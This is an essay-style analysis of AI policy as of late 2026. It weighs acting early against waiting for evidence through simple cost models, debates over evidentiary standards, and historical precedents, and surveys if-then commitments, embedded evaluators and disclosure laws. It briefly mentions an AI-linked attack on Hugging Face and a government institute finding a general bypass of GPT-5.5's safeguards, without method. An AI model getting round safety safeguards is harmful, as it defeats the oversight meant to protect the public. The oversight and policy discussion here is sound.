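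More than 100 experts wrote the second edition and made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. They would have struggled to agree on any. The contributors to the first edition included Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who publicly disagree about how much evidence a law needs.

### What waiting costs

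Suppose a government can prevent some harm from AI by acting now, at a cost of 5. The harm would cost 100, and there is a 10% chance that it is on its way. The government could instead wait for a clear warning. With probability *q* the warning arrives in time, and the government then acts at the same cost of 5. Otherwise it suffers the harm. On average, waiting costs:

0.1 × (5*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 10 − 9.5*q*

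Acting early costs 5 whatever happens. Waiting has the same expected cost when *q*, the probability of a timely warning, is about 0.53, so the government should act early if it thinks *q* is lower than that.

| Chance of harm | Cost of waiting if no warning comes | Acting early is better when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Never |
| 5% | 5 | Never |
| 10% | 10 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.79 |
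| 50% | 50 | 0.95 |

If the chance of harm is 1%, waiting is always better, because even without any warning it costs only 1 on average. But this depends on the harm costing only 20 times as much as the action. If the harm costs 1,000, a 1% chance of it gives a threshold of 0.50, almost the same as in the original example.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If no warning will come and early action would work, acting is worthwhile when the harm is more than 33 times as great as the burden of acting at the experts' estimate, or more than 263 times at the superforecasters'. Most people would put extinction far above both thresholds. But if a harm is large enough, almost any guess at its probability would justify acting. The same calculation would justify expensive defenses against alien invasion,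 which *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives as an example of a danger that governments sensibly don't worry about much.

### Takeoff speed and the chance of a warning

A warning is in time only if the government can respond before the harm arrives. If passing and enforcing a law takes 18 months, the government has plenty of time in a ten-year takeoff but not enough in a six-month one. Suppose *q* is 0.9 if takeoff is slow and 0.1 if it is fast. Waiting then costs 1.45 in the slow case and 9.05 in the fast one. Two people who agree about the size of the harm, its probability and the cost of preventing it should therefore still choose opposite policies if they disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

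An overall *q* can be misleading because warnings are most likely to be missing in the cases where people most need them. For example, someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% has an overall *q* of 0.66, which seems to favor waiting. But a fast takeoff is probably also more dangerous, since people have less time to fix mistakes. If the chance of harm is 20% in a fast takeoff and about 6% in a slow one, the average is still 10%, but the expected loss from waiting is now about 6, so acting early is better.

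The dispute over takeoff is only partly about *q*, because people also have to recognize a warning when it comes. OpenAI's staff had an early alert before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue, and readers of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic disagreed about what it showed. If evidence stays this ambiguous, a government could miss its chance to act even in a slow takeoff.

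### What the model leaves out

Governments can take partial measures. Suppose *q* is 0.3, so that waiting costs 7.15, and inspections costing 0.5 would raise *q* to 0.6. Waiting with inspections would then cost 4.8 in total, slightly less than acting early. This is the basic argument for rules that produce evidence. If the chance of harm is only 1%, however, the inspections would save less than 0.3, which is less than they cost. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can consistently oppose even these rules, unless the rules are very cheap or have other benefits.

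The model also assumes that early action always works. If it works only half the time, acting early costs 10 on average in the original example, and waiting can't cost more than that. But the case for early action is stronger if a government that waits has a 20% chance of a false alarm when no harm is coming, which raises the threshold for *q* from 0.53 to 0.62. The threshold rises by about the same amount if late action has to be harsher and costs 20.

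A government can more easily justify a cost it can stop paying than one it can't recover. Suppose a law costs 1 unit a year for five years, but has a 90% chance of lapsing after two because evidence shows that no harm is coming. Its average cost is then 2.3 units instead of 5. But a delayed drug can't help patients who have already died, and an agency seldom closes because its original purpose has gone.

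Finally, the 10% chance of harm is itself uncertain. Suppose 1% and 19% are equally plausible. A government that has to decide today should still use the average. But if research could first reveal which figure is right, the government would wait at 1% and act at 19%. With *q* at 0.3, its average cost would fall from 5 to about 2.9, so the research would be worth up to 2.1. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody knows how to do this research for extinction, so the government would still have to rely on guesses.

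### How much evidence should a law require?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 colleagues argue that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They set four goals: to list the ways AI could cause harm, to research how much AI adds to each existing risk, to list possible policies, and to plan which policies suit which circumstances. A follow-up article in *Science* (2025) adds that policy should itself help produce evidence faster.

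Casper and colleagues object that industries have long used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, in a debate on tobacco, to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They also quote S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped with its campaign to delay action and later broke with the company. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

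They also criticize the 2024 article for leaving out the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't specify which. Such ties don't refute the article's argument, and Tran and colleagues couldn't confirm a similar suspicion about businesses that write to regulators with the data they had.

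The tobacco case shows that companies can misuse doubt after the evidence is strong. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so by 1965 Congress had enough evidence but too little will to act on it. The case therefore doesn't support the broader conclusion people often draw, that governments should act while evidence is weak.

The effort to protect the ozone layer is a better precedent for that. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the layer. The United States banned most spray cans containing the gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. In 1987 countries agreed to cut production while researchers were still establishing the hole's cause, and they tightened the limits as evidence came in. But the chemists could test the main reactions in a laboratory, which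 nobody can do with an AI takeoff.

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. Bommasani's high standard applies only to highly committal policy, so it needn't block a duty to report accidents.

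California has since moved in this direction. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with Bommasani as one of its lead writers. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced models. Developers would also document eight things:

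- what each model is for, and its basic specifications
- their own assessments of its risks
- assessments by outsiders
- plans for reducing the risks
- what happens after release
- security measures
- use of computing power
- procedures for shutting a model down

Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By a February 2025 count, the EU had fully met nine of the 15 goals, while the United States, Britain and Canada had each met one, by having an institute. No country examined had the rule letting courts compare companies' documents.

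Much of the argument for making these duties compulsory is about the incentives companies face without them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A careful company may therefore avoid writing dangers down. If the law requires every company to record the same things, failing to keep a record becomes the legal risk. The rule has to be specific, though, or lawyers will make the documents as uninformative as they can.

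Critics say the list would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do some of the hardest things on it, such as risk assessments. They add that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Their first answer is too optimistic. The US National Environmental Policy Act is almost purely a process rule. It requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects but doesn't forbid the project. Even so, the full studies that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Most of the damage came from making projects wait for the paperwork. Requiring incident reports and records of computing use doesn't delay anything, so it is much safer than requiring a company to wait until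 someone has approved its documents.

### When precaution was costly

Tobacco and fossil fuels are also a biased sample, because both dangers turned out to be real. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and the US government, fearing a pandemic, vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until another outbreak appeared, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

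Japan shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Electricity prices rose, people heated their homes less, and more of them died in cold weather. The economist Matthew Neidell and his colleagues estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, warns that AI policy may repeat this kind of mistake. He compares fear of recursive self-improvement to the environmental movement's shift from opposing carbon emissions to distrusting energy use in general, and sees a risk of bans on AI progress in fields like biomedicine. He still supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. His employer would gain from lighter rules, but the harm he describes is real. If AI would have produced a good cancer drug in 2029, people would die because of a two-year delay, just as they would in an accident, though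 nobody could identify them.

Those who favor early action can reply that both historical mistakes involved large measures that were hard to reverse. Precautions can also be small and easy to reverse. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may well have been unnecessary, but the public lost very little by it. A pause across the whole industry would be more like shutting the power stations, because it would be a large measure and hard to reverse.

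### Policies that don't depend on one probability

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience, meaning policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. These include stronger defenses against hacking and biological attacks, research on AI's risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Such measures also help against ordinary criminals, so people can support them without believing in superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this approach with restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, which burdens everyone else. In their essay on probabilities, they ask how a government could persuade people who benefit from freely available models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

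In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, take the danger more seriously but propose something similar. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan argue that the government should now take "low-regret" steps, which do little damage if the risks turn out to be overblown, so that it could slow development later if necessary.

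Policies that suit every estimate may be too weak if the higher estimates are right. Suppose resilience measures cost 1 and reduce the damage from the harm by 30%. With a 10% chance of harm and a *q* of 0.1, waiting costs 9.05 without these measures and 7.35 with them, but acting early costs only 5. A government that rules out any policy justified only by a high estimate would therefore never consider acting early, which is the best option in this case.

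Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions can add to the danger. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, one theft or mistake affects everyone who depends on them, and fewer outsiders can study the models or build defenses. In the model's terms, early action might fail or make the harm more likely. This is plausible for a rule that limits AI to approved companies, but less so for one that slows every leading company equally, since that needn't reduce the number of companies or keep researchers out.

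### Deciding now what would trigger action

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes that companies and governments agree in advance what they will do if AI develops particular abilities. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must protect it from theft and, before releasing it, add safeguards that reliably prevent this use. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays. People who think such a model is decades away can sign the same commitment as people who expect it next year, because it requires almost nothing of them until the ability appears.

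Agreeing on a response in advance also saves time. A government that needs 18 months to write a law cannot use a warning that arrives six months before the harm unless the law is already written. If preparing in this way raised *q* in a fast takeoff from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss from waiting would fall from 9.05 to 5.25.

Someone still has to establish that the "if" has happened. METR's estimate, for example, leaves open whether Anthropic has reached its own policy's threshold of a doubled pace, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A commitment therefore needs to specify what the company must do when the evidence is inconclusive. If the company must act unless the whole interval is below 2, it should be acting already, but if it must act only when the whole interval is above 2, it could continue for a long time without acting. A comment AAP published on the 2026 Safety Report welcomes if-then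 commitments but calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

The "then" part of an if-then commitment also needs checking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, and OpenAI had no duty to follow its advice.

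A company can also change its mind. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that its models are safe enough. A company that stops alone loses customers to rivals who carry on, so a voluntary commitment is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive. The obvious remedy is a law that binds all the companies.

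On 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a general limit on the pace of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not cross without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't suggest values for them. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

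Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026). The length of the wait matters if the purpose is to learn something before proceeding. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar study would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. The company has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

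Some critics think the plan trusts the industry too much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown can suit the company in front. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If careful work can't do that, waiting 90 days between models only postpones the problem.

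### Which rules exist in December 2026

Several of the measures that would produce evidence now exist, but companies can abandon many of them.

| Measure | Legal duties | Voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Companies' own published investigations |
| Risk assessments and audits | The EU and California require developers to assess risks; EU rules on outside assessment are only partial | Outside auditors under a White House accord; government tests before release |
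| Embedded evaluators | None | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them |
| Disclosure of research acceleration | No dedicated rule, though companies selling shares must tell investors about major risks | OpenAI's two reports; METR's assessment of Anthropic |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require an outside audit. In September the leading companies signed the White House accord and promised to use independent auditors. By then the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry. Because it can demand documents, it may learn more than an auditor whose access depends on the company.

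Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic itself pays for the work and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't settled the standards for access, funding or reporting. Amodei's proposed law would require evaluators and treat them somewhat like bank supervisors.

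The US government has also intervened without a clear legal basis. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #167* that in May the White House wanted to see new models before release and be able to veto them, and that it blocked Anthropic from giving more customers access to Mythos. He doubts that this was legal. An informal veto can stop a dangerous release, but it produces little public evidence, because nobody has to publish the reasons.

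OpenAI has been the most open about research acceleration. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that the company wants the law to require every company to disclose this information. OpenAI's November report contains a small part of the model history, which nobody has yet written in full. The researchers who did the initial training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 18 November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These answers are more informative than the share of code that AI writes, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers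 to publish.

OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text they haven't seen, and hopes that companies will use it to agree on common limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but points out that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it.

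When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders can also compare companies only on what each one chooses to release. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he used little or no data from Anthropic because it hadn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI had. Anthropic's warning that its research might soon accelerate dramatically appeared in a stock market filing, which is covered by laws that protect investors. No comparable law requires a company that isn't selling shares to give the public the same warning.

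Congress could strengthen or weaken these duties. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin argued that the bill would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In his November essay, Amodei says federal law should set a minimum and let states demand more. Such a law would leave SB 53's reporting duties in place, while the earlier draft might have replaced some of them.
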